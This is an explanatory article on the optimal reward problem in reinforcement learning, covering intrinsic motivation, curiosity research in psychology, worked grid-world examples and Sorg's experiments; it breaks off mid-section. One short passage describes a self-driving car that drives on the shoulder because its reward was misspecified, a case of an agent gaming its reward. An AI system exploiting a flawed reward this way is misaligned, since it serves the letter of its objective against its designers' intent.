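# The optimal reward problem and whether curiosity makes up for limited planning

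## What is a reward function, and what is curiosity for its own sake?

The optimal reward problem is to find what a learning agent should pursue in order to best serve the engineer who builds it. An engineer who cares about one result can sometimes get more of it by building an agent that pursues something else, such as novelty. The computer scientists Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg and the psychologist Richard Lewis worked on the problem in papers from 2009 to 2011. Their work bears on an old puzzle in psychology, which is why animals and people go to some trouble to find out things that bring them no food, safety or mates. One explanation is that their minds cannot plan far enough ahead to judge what knowledge will be worth, and that a liking for discovery for its own sake makes up for this. Both the design problem and the explanation use the vocabulary of reinforcement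 learning, the study of how an agent can improve its behaviour through trial and error.

### An animal looking for food

Suppose a vole leaves its burrow to forage and follows a path to a fork. The left branch ends at a bramble with ripe berries, and the right branch passes through a gap in a wall where the vole has never been. The vole's *state* at any moment is its position and anything else that affects what happens next, such as how hungry it is. When it takes an *action* (go left, go right, eat), it enters a new state and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns these numbers. Suppose it assigns 1 to eating a berry and 0 to everything else. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the task of the agent, here the vole, is to find the policy that earns the most reward over time.

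"Most over time" needs a way of adding up. The usual measure, as Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains, is a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a berry eaten on the third step from now counts for 0.81 and one eaten on the twentieth for about 0.14. The *value function* gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there on. If the vole walks straight to the bramble and eats one berry, the value of being at the bramble is 1, at the fork 0.9 and at the burrow 0.81. At the fork, a step left and a step right both give zero reward, so only the values give the vole a reason to prefer left to right.

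The vole does not start out with these values. *Q-learning*, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, builds them from experience. The agent keeps a number Q(x, a) for each state x and action a, its estimate of the return from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. When the action yields reward r and leads to state y, the agent adjusts the estimate:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [ r + γ · max Q(y, ·) − Q(x, a) ]

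The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the step's value and the agent's previous one. The term max Q(y, ·) is the highest estimate for any action in the new state, and β sets how far each correction goes. Suppose β is 0.5 and every estimate starts at zero. The first berry raises the estimate for eating at the bramble to 0.5 and changes nothing else. On the second trip, the estimate for the step from fork to bramble rises to 0.225. The estimate for the step out of the burrow stays at zero until the third trip.

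An agent can speed this up if it also learns a *model*, a record of which state and reward follow each action. It can then rehearse steps in the model and learn from them as if they were real, which is a simple form of *planning*. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) tested this on a six-by-nine maze with a reward only at the goal, using a close relative of Q-learning. Without rehearsal, each early trip added one step to the learned route. With a hundred rehearsed steps for every real one, the agent had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip.

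Even with this kind of planning, a vole that always takes the best-looking action will never learn what lies beyond the gap in the wall, because once it has eaten at the bramble, its estimate is positive for going left and zero for going right. Such a vole is *exploiting* what it has learned, whereas *exploring* means trying another action in order to learn about it. If the vole explores the gap, it misses a meal today and benefits only if it finds something that improves later trips. In principle, an agent could calculate the value of exploring in advance by weighing what it might find and how the discovery would change its future behaviour. In practice, this calculation is hard, and many designers have preferred to make the agent act at random now and then, or to reward exploring itself.

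### Why every reward signal comes from inside the animal

When an animal eats a berry, the reward that drives learning is a signal that its nervous system produces. Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning obscure this by showing reward arriving from the environment, which suggests that the berry itself is the reward. The same berry can produce a strong signal or a weak one. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter tested them after they had eaten, they ran more slowly at once, before they could discover that the food was now less rewarding.

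The remedy is to draw the boundary between agent and environment inside the animal. The agent is then only the part of the animal that learns from reward, and everything else, including the rest of its brain, is the agent's environment. That environment includes the *critic*, which scores events. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) states that "the critic is in an animal's head." Even a pat on the head becomes a reward signal only after the brain has turned it into one. An animal's reward function is therefore a property of the animal, and evolution could have made it different, much as an engineer can choose which numbers an artificial agent receives.

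### Three distinctions

Psychologists call behaviour *extrinsically* motivated when someone does it for a separate outcome, such as a prize or a meal, and *intrinsically* motivated when someone does it for its own sake. If all reward signals arise inside the agent, the difference can't be whether the reward comes from outside or inside. Singh, Lewis and colleagues make this point in the 2010 paper *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* with two examples: a monkey's interest in a puzzle depends on the puzzle, which is outside it, and the appeal of food depends on satiety, which is inside. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, had earlier tried to distinguish the two by purpose. They said extrinsic reward serves one particular problem, while intrinsic reward helps an agent learn to solve a wide class of problems. By 2012 Barto described a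 continuum instead. Eating affects survival and reproduction quite directly, while exploring and playing affect them through a long and uncertain chain of causes. Intrinsic reward, in this sense, is reward for activities whose link to reproduction, or to an engineer's goal, is indirect.

Rewards can also be classified by origin, as *primary* or *secondary*. Primary rewards are innate. Secondary rewards are things an individual has come to find rewarding because they predicted primary ones. For example, a vole that has often found berries among brambles might come to find the smell of bramble leaves rewarding. In reinforcement learning, the value function provides secondary rewards, since a rise in predicted return can itself act as a reward. Intrinsic rewards can be primary, although people sometimes assume they must be secondary because food looks basic and curiosity looks derived. A vole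 could be born finding it rewarding to enter unfamiliar places. Singh and colleagues model intrinsic reward this way, as present from the start of the agent's life.

The third distinction is about why an animal seeks information. *Curiosidad y Exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish version of a 1966 article, opens with this contrast. An animal following a scent uses what it smells to find prey, but animals also often eagerly seek out sights and sounds that they put to no practical use. The first kind of curiosity is *instrumental* and the second is *terminal*. If the vole goes through the gap because it expects there may be food, its reward function need include only berries, and looking is valuable because of what the vole expects to follow. If it goes through because looking is itself rewarding, its reward function must include looking. An observer at the wall might be unable to tell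 these voles apart. Terminal curiosity may also have a biological use, but the animal need not foresee that use in order to be curious.

### From Hull's drives to artificial curiosity

For much of the twentieth century, the leading theory did not allow for a primary reward of this kind. Clark Hull's drive theory of 1943 traced all motivation to four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019, *A History of Human Motivation Theories*). In this theory, an unmet need creates a drive, and animals learn whatever behaviour reduces it. Anything else becomes rewarding only by association with drive reduction, and the association fades unless the two occur together again from time to time. Hull's theory could therefore explain why a rat explores only by supposing that exploration had led it to food, or out of danger, often enough to become a secondary reward.

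The evidence against this built up slowly. In 1930 Henry Nissen observed rats crossing an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar maze, even though rats normally avoid pain. In 1950 Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical latches, and learn to open them without error, without being rewarded with food or water. Sidowski and Lindsley note in *Harry Frederick Harlow*, a memoir of his career, that he found food, water and sex neither necessary nor sufficient to trigger such behaviour. *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia survey of this research, describes monkeys that learned to tell red screw eyes from green ones when their only reward was being able to remove and handle the red ones.

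Experiments with adult animals cannot settle whether exploration is a primary reward, because a defender of Hull can always point to some earlier occasion when exploring was rewarded. Daniel Berlyne based his case on what psychologists had learned about the conditions that govern exploration, particularly how early it appears. Infant monkeys handle objects within days of birth, which leaves almost no time for the long series of pairings that a secondary reward requires. Barto adds that the chance to explore continues to motivate animals without further pairing, whereas a secondary reward would lose its effect. Together, these arguments make it hard to derive exploration from hunger or fear, and they support treating it as a primary reward.

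It is less clear that these animals want knowledge, and the encyclopedia survey expresses doubt. Mice, rats and monkeys in a dark cage will press a lever just to switch on a light, and monkeys press more often the longer they have been in the dark. A drive for stimulation and for changes in stimulation would explain a good deal of the evidence, with learning as a by-product. Berlyne's preliminary findings suggest that this account is incomplete, at least for people. He showed his subjects a blurred picture, which they could replace by pressing a key. A sharp version of the same picture was a better reward than a sharp picture of something else. Both changed what was on the screen, but only the first resolved the uncertainty. He concluded that there are two kinds of exploration. *Specific* exploration is a search for a missing piece of information, and he reserved the word curiosity for the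 discomfort that prompts it. *Diversive* exploration is a search for stimulation from any source with about the right amount of novelty or complexity.

Artificial intelligence researchers reached similar ideas through engineering. Sutton's 1990 paper addressed the unexplored gap in the wall by adding an *exploration bonus* to the reward in the Q-learning update. The bonus was ε√n, where n is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action in that state and ε is a small constant. With ε at 0.01, an action untried for 100 steps earns an extra 0.1, and one untried for 10,000 steps earns an extra 1, as much as a berry. Because the agent also simulated untried actions in its model, the bonus for reaching a distant, neglected spot could raise the value of the actions leading to it.

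Sutton compared agents with and without the bonus in two mazes that changed partway through. In the first, a barrier closed the short route to the goal and a longer one opened, and both Q-learning agents found the new route after about 800 steps. In the second, the familiar route stayed open and a shortcut appeared, and only the agent with the bonus found it. An agent whose route has failed must look elsewhere, but one whose route still works has no reason to explore unless exploring is itself rewarded. However, the agent with the bonus collected reward at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened, and Sutton noted that it would eventually do worse than the agent without it in a world that never changes.

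Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of curiosity was closer to Berlyne's specific curiosity. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve one's model of the world. His first scheme, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, rewarded an agent whenever its model made a wrong prediction. As the model improved, the errors and the reward shrank, and the agent moved on as if bored. But a vole with this reward function might watch leaves flutter randomly in the wind for ever, since it would never learn to predict them. The 1991 version therefore rewarded *improvement* in the reliability of the predictions, which is impossible for pure noise. In an artificial world of 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, the model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

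Chentanez and colleagues wanted a curious agent to learn reusable skills. They put theirs in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out only if the bell rang while the room was dark and the music was playing. An agent with no learned skills needed fourteen actions in the right order to make the monkey cry out. The designers marked changes in light and sound as salient, and rewarded each such event in proportion to how poorly the agent had predicted it. The agent repeated an event until it could cause it reliably, by which time the reward had shrunk, and it kept what it had learned as a skill. It could then turn the lights or music on or off as a single step toward making the monkey cry out. This was again a reward for prediction error. Barto and Şimşek later also tried rewarding changes in the agent's models,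 which is closer to Schmidhuber's second scheme.

These projects measured success differently. Sutton counted visits to the goal, Schmidhuber measured the accuracy of a model, and Chentanez and colleagues measured how quickly the agent acquired skills and, in a further test, the number of steps between extrinsic rewards. Each designer chose a bonus by intuition about what is worth exploring, but intuition is a weak guide because an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving. Barto and Şimşek warned that an agent may pursue its intrinsic goals at the expense of the task, and suggested letting such rewards fade with time. Sutton's mazes show that the same bonus can help in one world and reduce reward in another. Designers had no agreed standard for choosing among rewards for novelty, surprise and learning progress, or for deciding whether to add any of them.

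## What is the optimal reward problem?

The optimal reward problem gives designers a standard for choosing among such rewards. An internal reward is good if an agent that pursues it earns a lot of the designer's reward, even if the two rewards differ. Designers usually assume that the two should match, because in the standard account of reinforcement learning one reward function both scores the agent and guides its behaviour. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) uses a chess program to show why a designer might use a different reward for each purpose. The designer wants the program to win, but a reward for winning arrives only once a game. The program may learn more easily if it also earns reward for capturing the opponent's queen, even though the designer doesn't value the capture itself.

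### The definition

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first stated the definition, in words, for agents that evolution designs. Sorg's version for an engineer is:

R* = arg max E[ U(h) | h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩ ], where R ranges over the set ℛ

The formula compares every candidate internal reward R in the set ℛ. G stands for everything about the agent except its internal reward, including its learning rule, its memory and its planning depth, which is the number of future steps it considers before it acts. Adding R to G gives a complete agent, G(R). Running this agent in the environment M produces a history h, the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. The designer's return, U, scores the history by adding up or averaging the designer's reward along the way. One run may be lucky, because chance can affect both the environment and the agent's choices, so E stands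 for the average score over all possible histories, weighted by their probability. The optimal reward R* is the candidate with the highest expected score.

The agent tries to earn as much of R as it can, but the amount it earns does not appear in the formula. R* may therefore be a reward that the agent is bad at earning, provided that its attempts serve the designer. The agent and the designer can also add up rewards differently. In many of the experiments, the agent discounts later rewards while the designer counts the food eaten. R may depend on the whole history, so ℛ can include a bonus for entering a place the agent has not visited before.

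Which reward is optimal depends on the agent, the environment, the designer's return and the set of candidate rewards. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) say in *Strong Mitigation* that the dependence on the agent is new. Earlier methods based rewards on an understanding of the environment and the designer's goals, and did not account for the agent's limitations.

The definition also assumes that designers know what they want. Sorg sets aside the case of an engineer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing, then finds it driving on the shoulder because nothing in its reward discouraged that. This engineer has specified the designer's reward incorrectly, so solving the optimal reward problem would only produce a car that is better at maximizing the incorrect reward.

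### One environment or many

In the evolutionary version, a fitness function F takes the place of the designer's return and scores an animal's whole life. If fitness is the number of offspring, the most direct internal reward would be 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. Animals of one design are born into different environments, and the optimal reward is the one with the highest expected fitness across them:

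R* = arg max Σ P(M) · E[ F(h) | h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

The sum runs over the possible environments, and P(M) is the probability of being born into environment M.

Sorg points out that the two versions are equivalent, because a coin toss can combine many environments into one. Suppose half of all voles are born in a valley where berries always grow in the same place, and half in a valley where the berries move about. A vole that finds only berries rewarding eats 10 a day in the first valley and 2 in the second. A vole that also finds new places rewarding eats 7 in either. The averages are 6 and 7, so evolution favours the reward for new places. The two valleys can be combined into a single environment that starts with a fair coin toss, then behaves like the first valley after heads and like the second after tails. The expected scores are still 6 and 7. Any other candidate reward would also keep its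 score, so the same reward is optimal in both versions. If the valleys are not equally likely, the coin can be biased to match. Conversely, a single environment is the special case in which that environment has probability 1.

The vole does not see the coin, so its current observation may not show which valley it is in, but its past observations are evidence about this. The 2009 definition covered only environments in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The later papers dropped this restriction, and Sorg treats the entire history as the state, which allows for the hidden coin.

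The best reward in this example depends on how likely each environment is. If the berries stay put in 80% of births, the vole that cares only about berries does best, with an average of 8.4. So the claim that evolution favoured a reward for novelty is partly a claim about how common different environments were.

The optimal reward problem involves an outer search, in which evolution or the designer looks for a reward, and an inner search, in which each agent then looks for a good policy during its life. Singh and colleagues expect the reward to capture what the environments have in common, such as the usefulness of berries, and the agent's learned values to capture local facts, such as where the brambles are. Liu, Singh and colleagues extend the outer search to teams in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, where each member gets its own internal reward and the designer judges the team's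 shared result.

### Five cells in a row

A small example shows how a different reward can help. Five cells lie in a row. The agent starts in the first, and food worth 1 lies in the fifth. At each step the agent moves left or right, and a move into the wall wastes the step. The trip ends when the agent reaches the food, and the designer wants this to take as few steps as possible. The agent has a correct map of the row but can look ahead only as far as its planning depth allows. Like Sorg's planning agents, it takes the action with the highest predicted return and breaks ties at random. Its discount factor γ is 0.99.

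With a planning depth of 0, the agent considers nothing and moves at random. From the first cell, half its moves hit the wall, so it needs 2 steps on average to reach the second cell. Let t be the average number of steps from the second cell to the third. The agent takes one step, and half the time it reaches the third cell. Otherwise it is back in the first cell and needs an average of 2 steps to return to the second, then t more to reach the third. So t = 1 + ½(2 + t), which gives t = 4. The same reasoning gives 6 steps from the third cell to the fourth and 8 from the fourth to the fifth. The whole trip takes 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 steps on average.

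With a planning depth of 1, the agent can predict the food only once it reaches the fourth cell. Until then, both actions have a predicted return of zero, so it moves at random. It takes an average of 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 steps to reach the fourth cell, then 1 more to reach the food. With a depth of 2, it moves at random only until it reaches the third cell, and the trip takes an average of 6 + 2 = 8 steps. With a depth of 3, the average is 2 + 3 = 5 steps. With a depth of 4, the agent can predict the food from the start and walks straight there in 4 steps. For a planning depth of d, the trip takes an average of (4 − d)(5 − d) + d steps.

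The discount matters at the two greatest depths. An agent in the fourth cell with a depth of 3 could eat now or move back and eat two steps later. Without discounting, the two plans would tie and the agent would sometimes delay eating. With γ at 0.99, eating now is worth 1 and eating later is worth about 0.98.

If the reward also includes a bonus of 0.1 for entering any cell that the agent has not visited on this trip, an agent with a depth of 1 predicts 0.1 for moving right from the first cell and nothing for bumping into the wall. From the second cell onward, the cell to the right is new and the one to the left is not, so the agent never faces a tie and reaches the food in 4 steps. Greater depths lead to the same choices. An agent with a depth of 0 still takes 20 steps because it never uses its reward.

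| Planning depth | Average steps, food reward only | Average steps, with bonus for new cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 13 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bonus saves 0, 9, 4, 1 and 0 steps at planning depths 0 to 4. It does not help an agent that cannot plan or one that can plan the whole trip, but it helps those in between. No reward could make the trip shorter than 4 steps, so the bonus is an optimal reward at every depth in the table, although at depths 0 and 4 it only ties with the plain food reward.

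The agent's map is already correct, so it learns nothing from the new cells. The bonus helps because it makes the agent move systematically instead of randomly. Information has no value to this agent, though an observer might well call it curious. Showing that a novelty bonus helps is therefore not enough to show that it replaces a calculation of what information is worth.

### What the definition guarantees

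If ℛ contains the designer's reward, then an agent with the optimal reward does at least as well, on average, as the same agent with the designer's reward, because the optimal reward is the one in ℛ with the highest average score. Singh and colleagues write that the optimal reward will by definition outperform the fitness-based one and never do worse. The definition guarantees only that it never does worse, since the two may tie.

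The guarantee applies only to the winning reward, not to novelty bonuses in general. Suppose the agent in the row starts in the fourth cell, right next to the food, with a planning depth of 3 and a bonus of 1 instead of 0.1. Moving right earns 2 (1 for the food and 1 for the new cell) and ends the trip. Moving left leads to three new cells, worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 after discounting, so the agent walks away from the food. A designer who compared this bonus with the plain food reward would choose the food reward, and the guarantee holds because the designer is free to reject the bonus. The guarantee also assumes that the designer knows the true expected scores. In practice designers estimate them from a limited number of runs, and a reward may win on a small sample by luck.

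The definition also implies that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a reward other than the designer's. "Unlimited" means that the designer can choose any rule for turning histories into actions. An internal reward can affect the designer's return only by changing what the agent does, and an unlimited agent with the designer's reward already acts optimally after every history. Sorg, Singh and Lewis conjectured this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), and Sorg derived it from the definitions in a dissertation a year later.

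An unlimited agent may start out ignorant of its environment, and it will explore whenever what it might find makes exploring worthwhile. But its curiosity is entirely instrumental, like that of the vole that goes through the gap only because there may be food beyond it. On this account, if terminal curiosity helps an agent get more berries, the agent must be limited in some way.

Whether an agent counts as limited depends on its environment. Planning 4 steps ahead is as good as unlimited planning in a row of five cells, but not in a row of ten.

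### Do limited agents gain?

Sorg compares four agents to separate the effect of a better reward from the effect of a more capable agent. The designer can choose either from a limited set of agents or from all agents, and must either use the designer's own reward or be free to use the best internal reward. The table shows the four results for the row of cells when the limited set contains only agents with a planning depth of at most 2.

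| | Best agent the designer can afford | Best agent without limits |
|---|---|---|
| With the designer's reward | A: 8 steps | B: 4 steps |
| With the best internal reward | C: 4 steps | D: 4 steps |

Moving right or down in this table gives the designer more options, so it can never make the result worse. B and D must be equal because unlimited agents gain nothing from a new reward, so C lies between A and B. The gap between A and B is the loss caused by the agent's limitations. A good internal reward may recover part of that loss, and in the row of cells it recovers all of it.

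Sorg's central claim is that C is strictly better than A for many environments and many kinds of limitation. This does not follow from the definition, and Sorg gives a reason to doubt it: an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others too. The row of cells shows that a limited agent can gain, but the agent with a depth of 0 does not. How often limited agents gain, and by how much, is an empirical question, which Sorg and his colleagues studied in simulated grid worlds.

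These experiments test a slightly easier claim than the one in the table. Agent A is supposed to be the best agent the designer can build with the available resources, with every setting tuned. Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so Sorg and colleagues fixed them at reasonable values and changed only the reward. Sorg argues that this demonstrates the claim in principle, since a single agent with fixed settings is itself a very limited set to choose from. That is true, but a designer who could adjust other settings might have closed the same gap without changing the reward.

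The comparison also doesn't count the computing time needed to find the reward. Bratman and colleagues call it *weak mitigation* when a better internal reward exists, and *strong mitigation* when searching for that reward is a better use of limited computing time than planning more deeply with the designer's reward. They found strong mitigation in a small foraging world, but only when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds to make each decision. With more time, the agent did better when it spent all of it on planning.

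### Bounded optimality

The idea of doing as well as possible within limits is older than the optimal reward problem. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, contrasted it in 1995 with perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment given what it has observed, as if thinking took no time. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the best program that its machine can run:

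best program = arg max V(l, M, **E**), where l ranges over the programs that machine M can run

In this formula, M is the machine, not the environment, **E** is the set of environments the agent may face, and V is the program's expected score across them. The score takes the program's speed into account. For example, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would lose every game because it would run out of time, even though it would choose perfect moves.

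Their paper includes an example with three decision rules. One gives an answer of quality 0.2 after two seconds, another 0.5 after five seconds, and another 0.7 after seven. If the answer is due after six seconds, the best program runs the five-second rule, because the seven-second rule gives a better answer but finishes too late on this machine.

In Russell and Subramanian's earlier work, a utility function defines the designer's problem, and the agent's program need not represent it. The optimal reward problem is narrower because the agent must plan or learn to maximise a reward, which the designer can adjust. The best such agent cannot outperform the bounded-optimal program for the same machine, because the agent is itself one of the programs that the machine can run.

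In the row of cells, the narrower approach leaves out a repair that does not change the reward. To apply the bonus, the agent has to remember which cells it has visited, and the agent with the plain food reward keeps no such record. A designer could instead use this memory to make the agent break ties in favour of cells it has not visited. This agent would also reach the food in 4 steps at a depth of 1. Under bounded optimality, the two repairs are equally good, so bounded optimality alone does not explain why a designer, or evolution, should put the repair in the reward.

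### Can a reward produce any behaviour at all?

A sceptic might go further and say that the framework is empty, because some reward will produce any behaviour one likes. Sorg proves something close to this. Let C(o, a) be any table of scores for taking action a after observation o, and set the internal reward to:

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ · Σ T(o′ | o, a) · max C(o′, ·)

T(o′ | o, a) is the probability, according to the agent's model, that o′ will be its next observation. An agent that plans without a depth limit values an action at its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. If C gives the later values, planning adds exactly what R subtracts, and the total is C(o, a). The agent's values therefore equal the scores in the table, however wrong its model is. Sorg's agent chooses actions at random but favours those with higher values, so a designer can pick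 scores that produce any pattern of behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen.

The worry is clearer in a simpler construction, where the designer chooses any policy and sets the reward to 0 when the agent follows it and −1 otherwise. Following the policy is then the only way to avoid a penalty. In the row of cells, a reward of 0 for moving right and −1 for moving left brings the agent to the food in 4 steps at any depth above 0. But this reward does not depend on the food, because the designer has already worked out the solution and encoded it in the reward.

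The objection is serious for an explanation of curiosity. Some reward function makes exploring optimal for an animal that explores, and another makes sleeping optimal for an animal that sleeps all day. Finding a reward function that produces either behaviour therefore doesn't explain it.

The result depends partly on the set ℛ of rewards being searched. Sorg's theorem needs a reward with a separate adjustable number for every combination of observation and action, which means 324 numbers in one of his foraging worlds. He also tried a compact reward with only four, based on food and on how recently the agent had been somewhere or done something there. Agents of every planning depth he tested approached the best possible score with the large table, but those with a planning depth below 4 levelled off short of it with the compact reward. Because a small set of rewards can fail, its success is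 informative. The search could have given novelty a zero or negative weight, so a positive weight is a finding about the agent and its world.

Sorg presents the generality as an advantage, since designing through rewards need not rule out any behaviour. He places rewards on a range, along which designers can choose how much of the solution to supply. At one end, the reward determines the agent's policy. At the other, the agent receives 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else, and has to work out how to get there.

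He also argues that rewards generalise across environments better than policies do. A reward affects behaviour through the agent's model, so when the environment changes and the model changes with it, the behaviour adapts. Suppose the row of cells is reversed, with the agent at the right-hand end and the food at the left. The agent whose reward dictates moving right pushes against the wall for ever. The agent with the bonus for new cells takes 4 steps, as before. A designer could repair the first reward by listing the correct move for each kind of row, but would have to work out those moves first. However, Sorg notes that a reward works only through planning or learning, which take time, whereas a fixed rule applies at once.

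This is a good reason to put a repair in the reward, but it shows only what is likely. Sorg's direct evidence, which he calls preliminary, is that one reward with the same weights worked well in two small grid worlds. The tie-breaking rule in the row of cells would also still work after the reversal, so repairs outside the reward can carry over too.

The objection changes what a defender of the curiosity hypothesis has to show. The defender must choose a modest set of possible rewards in advance, without building the desired behaviour into them, and must say which limitation curiosity is meant to make up for. The best reward in the set should then favour novelty or learning when the agent has that limitation, but need not when the limitation is removed.

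## What rewards help an agent with too little time to learn?

The agent in the row of cells had a correct map from the start. Most agents have to learn about their environment, and their lives may end before they have finished. Q-learning eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives if the environment stays the same and the agent gets enough experience. An agent with a long enough life could therefore pursue the designer's reward. Singh and colleagues, and later Sorg, searched for rewards that suit Q-learning agents with shorter lives.

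### Two boxes

Singh and colleagues built a six-by-six grid, with walls that divide it into four connected rooms. Two of the four corners each hold a box, which gives six possible environments, and each agent spends its whole life in one of them. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat during that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The designer counts the meals the agent eats in its lifetime.

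The agent observes its position, the state of both boxes, whether there is food in its cell and whether it is hungry. It is always hungry except for one step after a meal. Its internal reward could depend on hunger and the boxes but not on position. That leaves seven situations, and the search covered about 54,000 ways of assigning them rewards between −1 and 1. The experimenters also tuned the learning rate and the share of random actions for each candidate, so a reward was unlikely to do worse than another just because of poor settings.

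They ran the search under two conditions. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The table compares the best reward in each condition with the best version of the designer's reward, which is limited to two values, one for having just eaten and a lower one for everything else.

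| Situation | Food throughout: best reward | Food throughout: designer's reward | Late food: best reward | Late food: designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
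| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the best reward in either condition, a hungry agent gets a higher reward in the step when a box is half-open than in any other hungry step. With food throughout, the reward for opening a box is 0.1 or 0.2. With late food, it is −0.01, compared with −0.05 for every other hungry step. The smaller penalty acts as a reward because only the differences between rewards affect which policy is best in the long run. Adding 0.05 to every reward in the column would give 0.04 for opening a box, 0 for other hungry steps, and 0.35 or 0.55 for eating.

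An agent with this reward spends the first half of the late-food condition going to the boxes and opening them, although they are empty. When food appears, it already knows how to reach and open the boxes, and only has to learn that one more action, eating, is worthwhile. Singh and colleagues found that its meal count rose at a nearly constant rate from step 10,000 onwards. With the designer's reward, the count rose slowly at first and then faster, as the agent learned that opening boxes led to food. That agent had learned nothing about boxes in its first 10,000 steps, because it received −0.01 at every step whatever it did. Its estimates for all actions drifted towards the same value, −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so opening a box looked no better than any other action.

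With the best reward, the agent also learned to eat by going back and forth between the boxes, whereas with the designer's reward it mostly loitered beside one. In most of the six environments, an agent eats more by going back and forth, because an open box takes ten steps on average to close and the walk between the boxes takes fewer than ten on average. The best reward encourages this because a meal earns more when the other box is open too, as it often is when the agent has just come from there. Rewarding open boxes more strongly would not have improved the score further. With some candidate rewards, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but scored worse because it did not take the time to eat.

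The designer's reward had little chance of winning in the late-food condition, because when there is no food, only a reward for something else can teach the agent anything useful. The condition with food throughout is a fairer test, since a reward for eating alone could have won there, but it lost. Neither condition provides evidence about rewarding novelty, because the candidate rewards did not depend on how often the agent had opened a box before. Singh and colleagues describe the behaviour as play and manipulation, which is more accurate than calling it curiosity.

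### Optimistic starting values

Some of the gain from changing a reward can come merely from making its values negative. In the boxes experiment, the designer does not penalize hunger, but the best version of the designer's reward gives hungry steps a small penalty.

The penalty works through the agent's starting estimates. Suppose they are all 0, the learning rate β is 0.1, and each hungry step earns −0.01. After the agent first tries an action, its estimate for that action becomes 0.1 × (−0.01 + 0.99 × 0 − 0) = −0.001. The other actions in that state still have estimates of 0, so the agent prefers one of them on its next visit. It keeps choosing whichever action it has tried least until it finds food. If hungry steps earned 0 instead, all the estimates would stay at 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer an untried action. With the penalty, the starting estimates are *optimistic*,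 meaning that they are higher than the returns the agent actually gets.

*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) uses the optimal reward problem to study why people compare what they have with what they aspire to. It models the comparison by subtracting a fixed aspiration level from the reward. In a row of four cells with food in the last, an aspiration level of 0.95 changes the reward for an empty cell from 0 to −0.95 and the reward for food from 1 to 0.05. The agent learns to avoid each empty cell it has visited, so it moves on to the next one and soon reaches the food. In a seven-by-seven grid where agents lived for 2,500 steps and could stay at the food once they found it, agents with the best aspiration level collected an average of 2,097 units of the designer's reward, compared with 1,322 for agents given only the designer's reward. An aspiration level that was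 too high or too low reduced the score.

These agents' reward contains only food and a constant, though an observer who saw them seek out new places might conclude that they liked novelty. This creates a confound for the boxes experiment. Singh and colleagues' best reward beat the plainest version of the designer's reward, which gives a positive number for eating and 0 otherwise, by a large margin. But the best reward could use negative numbers as well as reward box-opening, and the plain version could do neither, so this comparison alone cannot separate the two effects.

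The second comparison separates them. The best version of the designer's reward used negative numbers, but it could not treat a half-open box differently from a closed one. It still did worse than the winning reward in both conditions, so the remaining gap comes from rewarding the agent for what it does with the boxes. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, even though the winning reward came from a much larger set of candidates and so had more chances to be lucky. Singh and colleagues averaged over many lives and found differences far larger than chance would produce, and the two agents behaved differently in ways that the rewards explain.

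### Fish or bait

The best reward in the boxes experiment added to the designer's reward, but Sorg found a case in which the best reward contradicts it. His grid has endless worms in the top right corner and endless fish in the bottom right, with barriers to walk around. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. An agent at the worms can eat one at every step. To eat a fish, it must carry a worm to the fish without eating it, and it needs a new worm for each fish. Fishing earns more of the designer's reward but is much harder to learn.

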